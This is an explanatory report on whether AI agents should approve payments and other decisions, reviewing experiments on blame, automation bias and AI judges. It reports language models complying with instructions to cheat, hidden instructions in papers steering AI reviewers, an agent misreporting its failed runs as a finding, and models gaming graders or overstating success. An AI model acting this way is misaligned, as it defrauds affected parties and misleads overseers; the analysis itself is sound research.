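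So far, neither side's effort has depended on who has the final say. In the full model, each chooses how hard to look, and delegation changes that choice. The principal has less reason to investigate if the subordinate can ignore what she finds. In the example, raising her chance of being informed by one percentage point is worth 0.28 if she keeps authority and 0.10 if she has given it away. The subordinate has more reason to investigate because she can no longer overrule him. Aghion and Tirole show that delegation therefore raises e, his chance of being informed, and lowers E, hers. If she kept looking as hard as before, she would gain from delegating once e rose from 0.9 to about 0.93. The usual argument for trusting employees with decisions is that they then work harder to find good answers.

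### Where the model fails for AI

An AI agent probably won't work harder because its approval is final. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate makes an effort because his favourite project brings him a private benefit, such as a better career. An AI agent has no career, and the company decides how much computing power to spend on each invoice. Delegation would then dilute responsibility, because the human would check less carefully and the AI agent wouldn't check more carefully to make up for it. Aghion and Tirole also suggest that an employee may accept lower pay in return for more authority, but an AI agent isn't paid. With the AI agent's effort fixed, the human can never do worse by keeping the final say.

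The model also assumes that a subordinate who knows nothing will admit it, which a language model may not do. Suppose that in the 10% of cases where the AI agent is uninformed, it approves a bad project and the company loses 300. The principal's expected profit falls to 47.8 if she keeps authority and 42 if she delegates. Keeping authority is then worth 5.8 instead of 1.8, but it prevents only a small part of the loss, because a principal who is rarely informed accepts most of the bad proposals.

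Many approvals also differ from the choice Aghion and Tirole model. They study new projects, where too much checking discourages a subordinate from looking for good ideas. They contrast this with monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, and more checking makes people behave better. Paying a fraudulent invoice is plainly wrong, so a company need not worry that checks will discourage its AI agent. But fear of a check won't make the agent behave better either, so checking helps only if it stops a bad payment or leads someone to change the agent.

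The principal in the model receives the profit herself, but the people who approve payments are usually employees, who care about a loss to the extent that it would affect their pay, reputation or job. If the log names only the agent, that effect may shrink to almost nothing, along with the employee's reason to check the payment. Naming an owner restores some of that reason. An owner can also change how well the agent serves the company, which the basic model leaves out. In the example, raising α from 0.8 to 0.9 under delegation would be worth 9, five times as much as the formal right to decide. An owner who adds a rule about new bank accounts may therefore do more good than a manager who signs every payment.

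Aghion and Tirole also describe a middle ground between keeping authority and giving it away. The subordinate can act without permission, but the principal can later review the decision and reverse it at a cost, which she will do only if the mistake is serious enough. This closely resembles an AI agent that approves within limits under an accountable owner. The arrangement suits refunds in store credit or code changes that a developer can undo, but not bank transfers to new accounts.

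### What each side would have to show

Critics would have to show that people take less care, or escape blame more easily, when the log lists an AI agent and an owner than when it lists a manager who relies on the agent. Comparing a careful human with an unsupervised machine wouldn't show this, because few defenders of AI signatories propose leaving the machine unsupervised, and managers rarely have time to be careful. Experiments on blame can test part of this by changing only who made the decision. A critic who believes in the responsibility gap would also have to explain why the person who set the agent's limits lacked enough control to answer for the result. This will be easier to explain for agents with wide discretion than for agents that match invoices.

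Defenders would have to show that the human signature they want to remove catches few mistakes. They would also need evidence that the named owner had the power to prevent a loss and that companies actually question the owner afterward, because an owner whom nobody questions isn't being held responsible. Anyone who follows Danaher would have to show that the decision has no right answer, and that sparing the decision-maker matters more than giving the person affected someone to question.

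Evidence could favour either side without settling the philosophical question of who is responsible. Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a year, and its AI agent misses ten frauds of $8,000 each. A manager who spends 30 seconds on each invoice before signing will need about 83 hours, which costs about $5,000 at $60 an hour, so signing off saves money if the manager stops even one fraud. But an owner could spend the same 83 hours making about 500 ten-minute calls to suppliers whose bank details had changed, which might stop most of the frauds. The company should keep the manager's signature only if the manager would stop more frauds than the calls would.

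## Experiments on blame and honesty when a machine decides

Economists measured how delegation shifts blame between people before they tested it with AI. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had groups of four students in Zurich divide 20 points, worth three Swiss francs each. The first player could choose a fair split of five points each or an unfair one that gave the first two players nine each and the other two one each. In some versions, the first player could also hand the choice to the second, who could not refuse. One of the last two players could then spend a point to take up to seven away from the others.

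In the main version, with 144 students, first players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. Those who delegated lost only 1.31 if the second player then chose the unfair split, while the second player lost 3.96. Many first players seem to have expected this, since only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, but 56% did when someone could. First players also earned more on average by delegating than by choosing either split themselves.

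In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerized die, which had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. This is closer to delegating to AI, because punishing a die is pointless. The table shows the average points players lost after an unfair split.

| Who chose the unfair split | First player's loss | Second player's loss | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player (human delegate available) | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
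| Human delegate | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| First player (die available) | 4.64 | 0.35 | 4.99 |
| Die | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |

When a human delegate chose, most of the punishment moved to the delegate, but the total did not shrink. When the die chose, the total fell by about a quarter, and the first player received most of the remaining punishment. The drop gives some support to critics who fear that AI approvers dilute responsibility. But a manager can have good reason to trust an AI agent that has matched thousands of invoices correctly, and so might be treated more leniently than someone who left the choice to chance.

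Bartling and Fischbacher could best predict punishment from how much each player's action had raised the probability of the unfair split. If people judge an AI agent's accountable owner the same way, they will be harsher on an owner who let the agent pay new bank accounts without a phone call to confirm them than on one who required the call. However, the students were surprisingly lenient about delegation that looked strategic. Even when first players could get the unfair split only by delegating, they lost an average of just 1.53 points for it.

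### Machines as partners and delegates

Sharing a decision with a computer seems to reduce people's sense of responsibility about as much as sharing it with another person. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reports an experiment in Germany with 399 participants, most of them students. The decision-makers could split money equally or take slightly more for themselves and leave the recipient with much less. Some decided alone, while others shared the decision with a second person or a computer. When the decision was shared, the selfish split took effect only if both chose it. The computer chose the selfish split as often as people had in an earlier session.

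On a scale from 0 to 100, people felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome when they shared the decision with another person than when they decided alone. When their partner was a computer, they felt about two points less responsible than with a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guilt and choices did not differ significantly between the three versions. Participants answered before they knew the outcome, so they were predicting their guilt about a selfish split that might never happen.

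The abstracts of the two versions of this work differ. Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), in *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, while the published version by Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) reports none. The full paper suggests that the effect depends on the question asked. People felt about 19 points more responsible for the second player's payment when a computer made that player's choice, which makes sense because the second player then had no say.

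People who feel less responsible can still be blamed by others. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether delegating to a machine protects them from that blame. At a German university, 149 participants solved ten visual puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's payment. The delegate was either a person or an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The affected participant could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4. Nobody gained by causing a failure, so the situation is more like an honest mistake with an invoice than the selfish choices in Zurich.

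Most people were forgiving. After a failure, participants who had relied on their own answers received an average bonus of €0.85, and those who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30. With a human delegate, the figures were €0.73 and €0.83. Delegating to the algorithm therefore raised the bonus by about 44 cents, compared with 10 cents for a human, and only the first increase was statistically significant. But Feier and colleagues don't report a test of the gap between the two increases, so they haven't shown that delegating to a machine protects people better than delegating to a person. Participants didn't take much advantage of the leniency. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, and that difference was not significant.

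Gogoll and Uhl had earlier found nearly the opposite. According to Kirchkamp and Strobel's summary of the experiment, impartial observers gave larger rewards for delegating to a person than to a computer, whatever the outcome. About 27% of participants delegated to the computer, compared with 73% for a person.

### Advice, teamwork and blame

A manager who signs after reading an AI recommendation is following or rejecting advice. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) reports that people punished a selfish choice more harshly if the decision-maker had been advised to be generous, and more leniently if the advice was to be selfish. Punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI system or a person, but people held selfish decision-makers more responsible when they had followed AI advice rather than human advice.

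If the same is true of mistakes, an accounts payable manager would be safer following a wrong recommendation than overriding a correct one. That would give the manager a reason to approve whatever the software approves, even when in doubt. The experiment was about selfishness, though, and people may judge an honest error differently.

People may also blame a person more when that person's teammate is a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Each participant read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful lending mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't show which member was at fault. Participants rated the human member as 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI system instead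 of a person. They did this even when they imagined being the human member.

Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI as having less freedom to choose, which seemed to explain the effect. They did not preregister the studies (publish their plans beforehand), and all four used imaginary loan cases. Still, the effect appeared in every study, for minor filing errors as well as serious harm.

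Other work suggests that people will blame an AI system if it clearly made the harmful choice. In a scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party tells the other to make money, and the other decides on its own to hack bank accounts. Participants blamed the hacker more, whether that was the human or the AI. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people saw even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, though they still regarded the assistants strongly as tools.

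### Why the results conflict

Many of these results are easier to reconcile given what each experiment compared. Working with a machine could make people seem less responsible than acting alone, but more responsible than working with another person. The Zurich figures fit this pattern. First players lost 4.64 points when they made the unfair choice themselves, 2.98 when they left it to a die and 1.31 when they left it to a person. Nyilasy and colleagues compared AI teammates only with human ones, so we would expect them to find that AI increases human responsibility.

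Kirchkamp and Strobel found no such difference between computer and human partners, but they asked people how responsible they felt for a deliberate choice, while Nyilasy and colleagues asked about a mistake that nobody could trace. The results from Feier and colleagues are harder to reconcile with these findings, since their participants were not clearly more lenient when someone delegated to a person. That may be because the delegators had nothing to gain from a bad outcome, so they had less guilt to shift to someone else.

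If the pattern is real, the effect of an AI approver depends on who approved payments before. When an AI agent takes over from a manager who signed every payment, colleagues would probably blame the manager less for a fraud than if the manager had signed. But if the agent replaced a junior clerk, they would probably blame the clerk's supervisor more, because the clerk would no longer share the blame. None of these experiments tested what happens when an organization names an accountable owner in advance, as most defenders of AI approvers propose.

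### Calling AI a tool or an employee

What an organization calls its AI could also affect how carefully people check its work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third read that the drafts came from a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same in each case.

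Across all the managers, the AI employee label had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes. But in an earlier survey of 1,261 managers, including these 813, 23% had said that their organization already listed AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts. Among managers from such organizations, the AI employee label made a clear difference compared with the AI tool label:

| Outcome | AI tool | AI employee |
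|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (score out of 100) | 44 | 37 |
| Asked for another reviewer, at a possible cost | 50% | 72% |
| Share of accountability assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Share of accountability assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score combines how many errors a manager found with how many of the manager's corrections were right. *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that one manager said people in their organization ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when Kevin is an AI agent. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles says managers who ask for another reviewer are "kicking it down the road" because they feel checking is no longer their job.

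Asking for help was often sensible, though. Managers earned a bonus for requesting another reviewer if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and those from organizations with AI on the org chart caught only 37% on average, even when the AI was labeled a tool. In a real company, a second reviewer would take extra time but might find some of the errors the first one missed.

This result calls for caution for several reasons. If 23% of the 813 managers came from organizations with AI on the chart, each label group included only about 60 of them. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), does not mention this subgroup, and the full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't check whether the comparison was planned. The evidence that the label shifted accountability more in these organizations than in others is also weak by the usual statistical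 standard.

The descriptions differed in more than the label. Managers in the AI tool group read that they had produced the drafts themselves, with a tool they had recently started using. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had done the drafting and had been on the team for six months. People may check their own work more carefully than someone else's, regardless of how the software is labeled.

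Public accounts have made the finding sound more general than it is. The consulting firm BCG employs three of the paper's four authors at its research institute. Its article *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) says that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was "framed as an employee", but this summary leaves out that the result applied only to some managers. Fortune (2026) wrote that the practice was making human employees worse at their jobs.

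In this experiment the AI only drafted the documents, and a human manager still signed them off. Naming an AI agent as the approver seems like a stronger hint that the work is someone else's job, but Wiles and colleagues did not test that. They also did not test their recommendation to give every agent a human owner who is explicitly accountable.

### Dishonest instructions

An AI agent can also make it easier for its owner to cheat. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid the most. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had to delegate this to a simple computer program. In the second, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were very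 similar.

| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial let people profit from false reports without asking for one. A finance director could do much the same by telling a refund agent to "protect our margins". If the agent then rejected valid claims, the director could say that nobody had told it to. An instruction to "reject one valid claim in five" would be much harder to excuse. An accountable owner should therefore have to set specific rules.

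The 15% figure probably exaggerates how many people would cheat openly, because anyone who set the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as dishonest. But the main results held when the researchers measured the size of the false reports instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI agent. They asked the human and the AI to cheat about equally often. Human agents often refused, even though they earned more for following instructions, while language models usually complied. When the instructions called for as much cheating as possible, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time.

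Köbis and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a tax-reporting task. Participants earned money and reported their income, knowing that 35% of the amount they declared would go to the Red Cross. This time, participants asked for slightly more dishonesty from AI agents, which they wanted to declare about 83% of the income on average, compared with 85% for human agents. The AI models carried out about 60% of the fully dishonest instructions, while human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% across the two tasks.

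These results matter for segregation of duties, which works partly because a second person can refuse. A clerk whose boss asks them to approve a fake invoice might refuse or report it, while an AI agent might simply approve it. The most effective remedy in the experiments was an explicit ban on false reporting at the end of the user's message. General reminders about honesty were much less effective on the three newer models. But a boss who wants to cheat will not add the ban, so a company would need someone else to control that part of the instructions.

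The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Köbis and colleagues point out that written instructions to software may also leave more evidence than a private conversation with a clerk, which could deter some people from giving such instructions.

Delegating to machines does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated their decisions in a game where everyone risks a loss if the group contributes too little. Selfish players can hurt themselves in that game, whereas people who misreported die rolls lost nothing by doing so.

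In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 with another person and could involve ChatGPT in the decision, although this took much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave less than the others. People who already planned to give little may have been keener to involve ChatGPT, so the result does not prove that using it made participants less generous.

### What small-stakes games leave out

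The amounts of money in these experiments were small. In Zurich, an unfair first player saved about nine francs in punishment by delegating to another person. In the first experiment by Köbis and colleagues, lying about every roll earned an extra 25 cents. A manager who might lose their job has much more reason both to check an invoice and to blame the software.

The people who assigned punishment in the laboratory had no reputation to protect. In a company, the executive who decides whom to blame for a fraud may have bought the AI system, and would then have a reason to blame the manager who used it, even if a neutral observer would not.

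These experiments are a better guide to how colleagues and customers react than to who will be liable. Participants reacted to a short description or a simple game, while a court hears evidence and applies rules about who must pay. Air Canada's customer got compensation regardless of whether the public would have blamed the chatbot.

Delegation could become a weaker excuse when the same people deal with each other repeatedly. Bartling and Fischbacher ran one version of their game for ten rounds, and players did not become harsher towards those who delegated. Delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. But the players were anonymous and changed groups each round, so nobody could learn that a particular player always delegated the unfair choices. A chief financial officer deals with the same head of accounts payable every month, and would probably be less forgiving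 after the same AI agent had paid a third fraudulent invoice.

In most of these games, everyone also knew who had made the choice, which is often unclear at work. Lee (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management. Some used AI systems that made important decisions, which the workers then had to explain to the people affected. Lee found that responsibility could stay with the workers after the authority to decide had moved to the AI. So few interviews cannot show how common this is, but it could happen, for example, when an AI agent refuses a customer a refund and the customer can speak only to an employee who had no power to approve it.

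## Tests of human and AI reviewers

A sign-off prevents a loss only if the reviewer catches the bad request. Psychologists and economists have tested human reviewers for decades, mostly in aviation, medicine and hiring. Tests of AI reviewers are much newer, and many concern research. Few if any studies compare people and AI agents on the same invoices, so a company choosing between them has to rely on evidence from other kinds of work.

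### Why people approve what the software approves

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, leads to errors of omission and commission. A manager makes an error of omission by paying a fraudulent invoice because the software raised no alarm, and an error of commission by paying it on the software's recommendation even though the screen shows the changed bank account.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch the gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them when something needed attention. When the aid did not flag a problem, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who saw the same gauges without the aid.

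Rare problems are also easier to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Most companies receive far more genuine invoices than fraudulent ones, so an experiment that plants errors in every document probably overstates how well human reviewers catch errors at work.

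More accurate AI can make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. Some got recommendations from a better AI system and some from a worse one. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications, followed its recommendations more automatically and assessed candidates less accurately than those with the worse AI, who learned when to distrust it. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters.

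The experiment suggests that a manager's signature adds less as the AI improves. If the AI recommends a bad payment only once a month, the manager has little reason to look for it. The result is still no reason to buy worse software, because a company that lets the better AI decide alone gets the full benefit of its accuracy.

Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. All of them could consult a language model's advice on six cases, but for half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small, and the advice contained far more errors than a company would tolerate. Still, the EU AI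 Act relies partly on overseers being aware of automation bias, and these doctors had much more training than most managers who approve invoices.

People can also trust software too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave too little weight to an AI system's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The researchers concluded that a hospital would usually do better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

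### What a human adds to an AI's decision

Governments often require a human to oversee software without checking whether humans can do it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, while others require officials to keep their discretion or to have meaningful input. Green found that people generally cannot do what the policies ask of them. They accept wrong recommendations and override correct ones. Green also thinks the policies do harm, because they make flawed software look safe and leave front-line staff to take the blame. Critics make the same complaint about doctors who sign health insurers' denials in bulk.

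Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and to put the plan to public review, before it uses the software. A company could easily apply the evidence requirement. For example, it could slip 50 fake invoices into a manager's queue over a few months and count how many the manager rejects. A count as low as three would show that the manager's sign-off is mostly a formality.

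The broadest evidence on human and AI combinations comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), who combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small difference. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed more promise. It also mattered who was better to begin with, as in two of the experiments they discuss:

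| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were better than the AI at identifying birds could apparently tell when to overrule it, but people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews overruled it when it was right. Approving an invoice is also a decision, and if the AI matches invoices more accurately than the manager, giving the manager the last word may well make the results worse.

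These results may not apply directly to formal sign-off, for two reasons. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them tested much weaker AI than today's. In most of them, the human could also change the AI's answer in either direction. When a company requires two signatures, either reviewer can block a payment but neither can approve one alone, so a manager cannot let through a fraud that the AI has caught.

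Breast cancer screening comes closer to a two-signature system, because in Sweden two radiologists normally read each scan. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report the results of MASAI, a trial there with about 106,000 women. In one group, an AI system scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. This group's radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system. They did 44% less reading and raised only slightly more false alarms.

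The AI in this trial marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and decided which scans deserved a second look, but it never made the final decision. A finance department could similarly have an AI agent send the riskiest tenth of its invoices to two people, who would then have time to ring the supplier.

### Current tests of AI judgment

An AI reviewer does not get tired and can read every line of every contract. It is less clear whether it can judge a request when it has no rule or answer key to apply. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with research proposals in AI safety. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points. AI models had to say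 which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

The highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near 50%. With so few pairs, the test is weak evidence of which model is best.

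Human judgment was not very reliable in the test either. Before the discussions and the removal of weaker cases, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. Discussion and the focus on confident answers raised it to 68%, and dropping the close calls raised it to 77%. A manager who approves a research budget alone in an afternoon is working under the conditions that produced the 53% figure.

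The conditions may have been unfair to both the people and the models. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, doubted that either had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 also did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, scoring 69%. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one stuck to it.

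More thinking time may not help a reviewer make better decisions. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested whether models could choose the better path at decision points in long tasks. Letting them reason for longer did not make their choices more accurate, probably because the deciding evidence appeared only later in the work. A human or AI approver has the same difficulty when deciding whether to sign a three-year contract with a new supplier.

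Skill at well-defined work is also an imperfect guide to judgment. *The Tasteful Agent* compared 11 models' judgment scores with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The correlation was 0.63, so coding scores accounted for about 39% of the variation in judgment scores. The four best coders were within 4 points of each other on the coding test but 10.7 points apart on judgment. A company can therefore learn only a little from a vendor's coding score about how well a model would judge its contracts.

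In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found a similar divide when they gave AI models tasks done by staff at Epoch AI, a research group, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The best two models met 65% of the requirements, and did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgment. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, set a limit too low in an experiment, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An AI approver that made this kind of mistake might take a broken data feed as a sign that a supplier had stopped delivering.

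A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard. But these tests mostly measure how well models do the work themselves, and a model could be better or worse at approving someone else's work.

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. AI judges agreed only weakly with these ratings, and telling them to act like scientists or letting them look things up barely helped. A small model trained on the ratings did much better and was about as consistent with the scientists as human peer reviewers are. A company with thousands of past refund decisions could train a reviewer in the same way, but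 the reviewer would also learn the company's past mistakes.

### Leniency and manipulation

An approver that says yes too easily is worse than its overall accuracy suggests. If 10 invoices in 1,000 are fraudulent, an agent that approves everything is right 99% of the time but catches no fraud. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found a strong bias towards approval when language models judged feedback on students' computer programs. The models recognised 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Invoice fraud is a different task, and newer models may be stricter. But a company that buys an AI approver should ask what share of bad requests it rejects, and ignore any figure that combines good and bad requests.

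The wording of a request can matter more than its content. According to *AI 161 Part 1*, Christoph Heilig tested 18 OpenAI models and found that all of them rated some kinds of literary-sounding nonsense above coherent prose, with no improvement over time. Presumably, the right style could also get a refund request or business case a better verdict than it deserves. People fall for good prose too, but a fraudster who learns what impresses one manager has learned little about the next, whereas every copy of a model is likely to share the same weakness.

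Someone who knows that an AI will read a request can word it to influence the AI. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. A supplier could try something similar with an invoice. Limits that the agent cannot change, such as a block on new bank accounts, protect the company even when the text fools the agent.

The submitter may be another AI agent, which may not need dishonest instructions to win undeserved approval. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, but if it is right, a coding agent and an AI reviewer could settle on changes that satisfy the reviewer without solving the customer's problem.

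AI models are also poor judges of their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises its answer as "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Owen and Bye asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper, and the agents achieved at most 15% of that method's gains.

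Humans show a version of this bias too. The scientists in Evans's survey gave higher ratings to ideas that resembled their own. Segregation of duties deals with this by giving the review to someone else. An AI agent that approves code written by another agent running the same model breaks that rule, even if the two have different names and logins.

### Why a second AI may be a weak second signature

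Two signatures protect a company only to the extent that the second reviewer catches what the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses a share p of bad requests. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss the same bad request is p × p. If they tend to miss the same requests, a correlation ρ (rho) between their misses raises the chance to

p² + ρp(1 − p).

The second term is the covariance of the two misses, which measures how much they occur together. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's miss says nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same requests. Dividing the formula by p gives the chance that the second reviewer misses a request that the first has already missed, p + ρ(1 − p). With p at 10%, the results are:

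| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that the second reviewer repeats the first one's miss | Bad requests that pass both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 55 |
| 0.8 | 82% | 82 |
| 1 | 100% | 100 |

One reviewer alone would let through 100 of the 1,000 bad requests. Adding a second reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the first's would cut that to 10, but if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, 55 would still get through. By this arithmetic, a careless human can be a better second reviewer than a careful AI. Adding a person who misses half of all bad requests, but whose errors are unrelated to the first reviewer's, would cut the number to 50.

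Nobody seems to have published ρ for AI agents that approve payments, but language models make many of the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On one large set of tests, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another set, they did so 42% of the time. Pairs from the same developer or with the same underlying design agreed more often.

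These percentages cannot go straight into the formula because they measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, while ρ depends on how often both are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) comes closer to measuring this joint error rate. All 37 models it tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. If each model had missed half the questions independently, the expected number missed by all 37 would have been practically zero. Differences in difficulty help explain the overlap, but frauds vary in how hard they are to detect too. A few of the answer keys were also wrong. In seven cases at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and in six of those the question was faulty.

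Buying the second agent from a different company may help less than it seems. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found that both developers' models confidently gave some of the same wrong answers. The sample was too small to show how common this is. But a rule that sends a payment to a human only when the two agents disagree, or when one is unsure, will miss any case where both confidently make the same mistake.

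Better models could make the problem worse, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that more accurate models had more similar errors. For example, if upgrading a company's two agents halved each one's miss rate from 10% to 5% but raised the correlation between their misses from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of bad requests that passed both would fall only from 3.7% to about 3.6%.

Deliberate attacks are even harder to guard against. A fraudster who finds an invoice that fools one agent will send more like it, and a second agent running on the same model will probably approve those too. The organization could not predict this from the agents' past error rates.

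A human second reviewer has a similar problem if the AI's verdict is on the screen. The students in the flight simulator missed 3% of problems when they worked without the aid, but 41% when the aid failed to flag them. If a manager behaved the same way behind an AI that misses 10% of frauds, about 4.1% of frauds would get past both, instead of 0.3%. Hiding the AI's verdict until the manager has decided would keep the two reviews separate, but it would take up most of the time the AI was supposed to save, so it makes sense mainly for large payments or a random sample.

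Companies can measure the correlation themselves. If each reviewer misses 20 of 200 planted fake invoices and both miss the same 11, the joint miss rate is 5.5% and ρ is 0.5. Companies can also choose a second check that fails for different reasons, such as a fixed rule that holds every payment to a new account. Jain and colleagues found that letting a small minority of AI judges veto an answer worked better than a majority vote. But vetoes also cause more false alarms. If either of two reviewers can veto an invoice, and each independently rejects 5% of good invoices, almost 10% of good invoices will be held up.

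### Which decisions suit which reviewer

An AI agent is probably the better approver when the answer is in the records and the volume is high, as in matching invoices to orders or checking expense claims against a written policy. A person's attention fades after the first hundred items, and a person working with an AI's help may be less accurate than the AI alone. Where the rule is exact, an ordinary program is better than a person or an AI.

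People do better when the deciding fact is outside the records. A clerk can phone a supplier to check whether it really changed banks, and a warehouse manager can see that half the delivery is missing. An agent can be told to ask for such facts, but somebody still has to find them. If they have the time and the authority to say no, people are also the safer choice for unusual cases, where a company has no past decisions on which to test an agent.

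Neither human nor AI reviewers are reliable at judging open-ended proposals, such as which research project to fund or which new market to enter. *TASTE* suggests that experienced researchers are still better at this than AI, but much of their advantage appeared only after they had talked to each other. For these decisions, a company would probably gain more from having two people argue about the proposal before either signs off than from adding an AI's sign-off to one person's.

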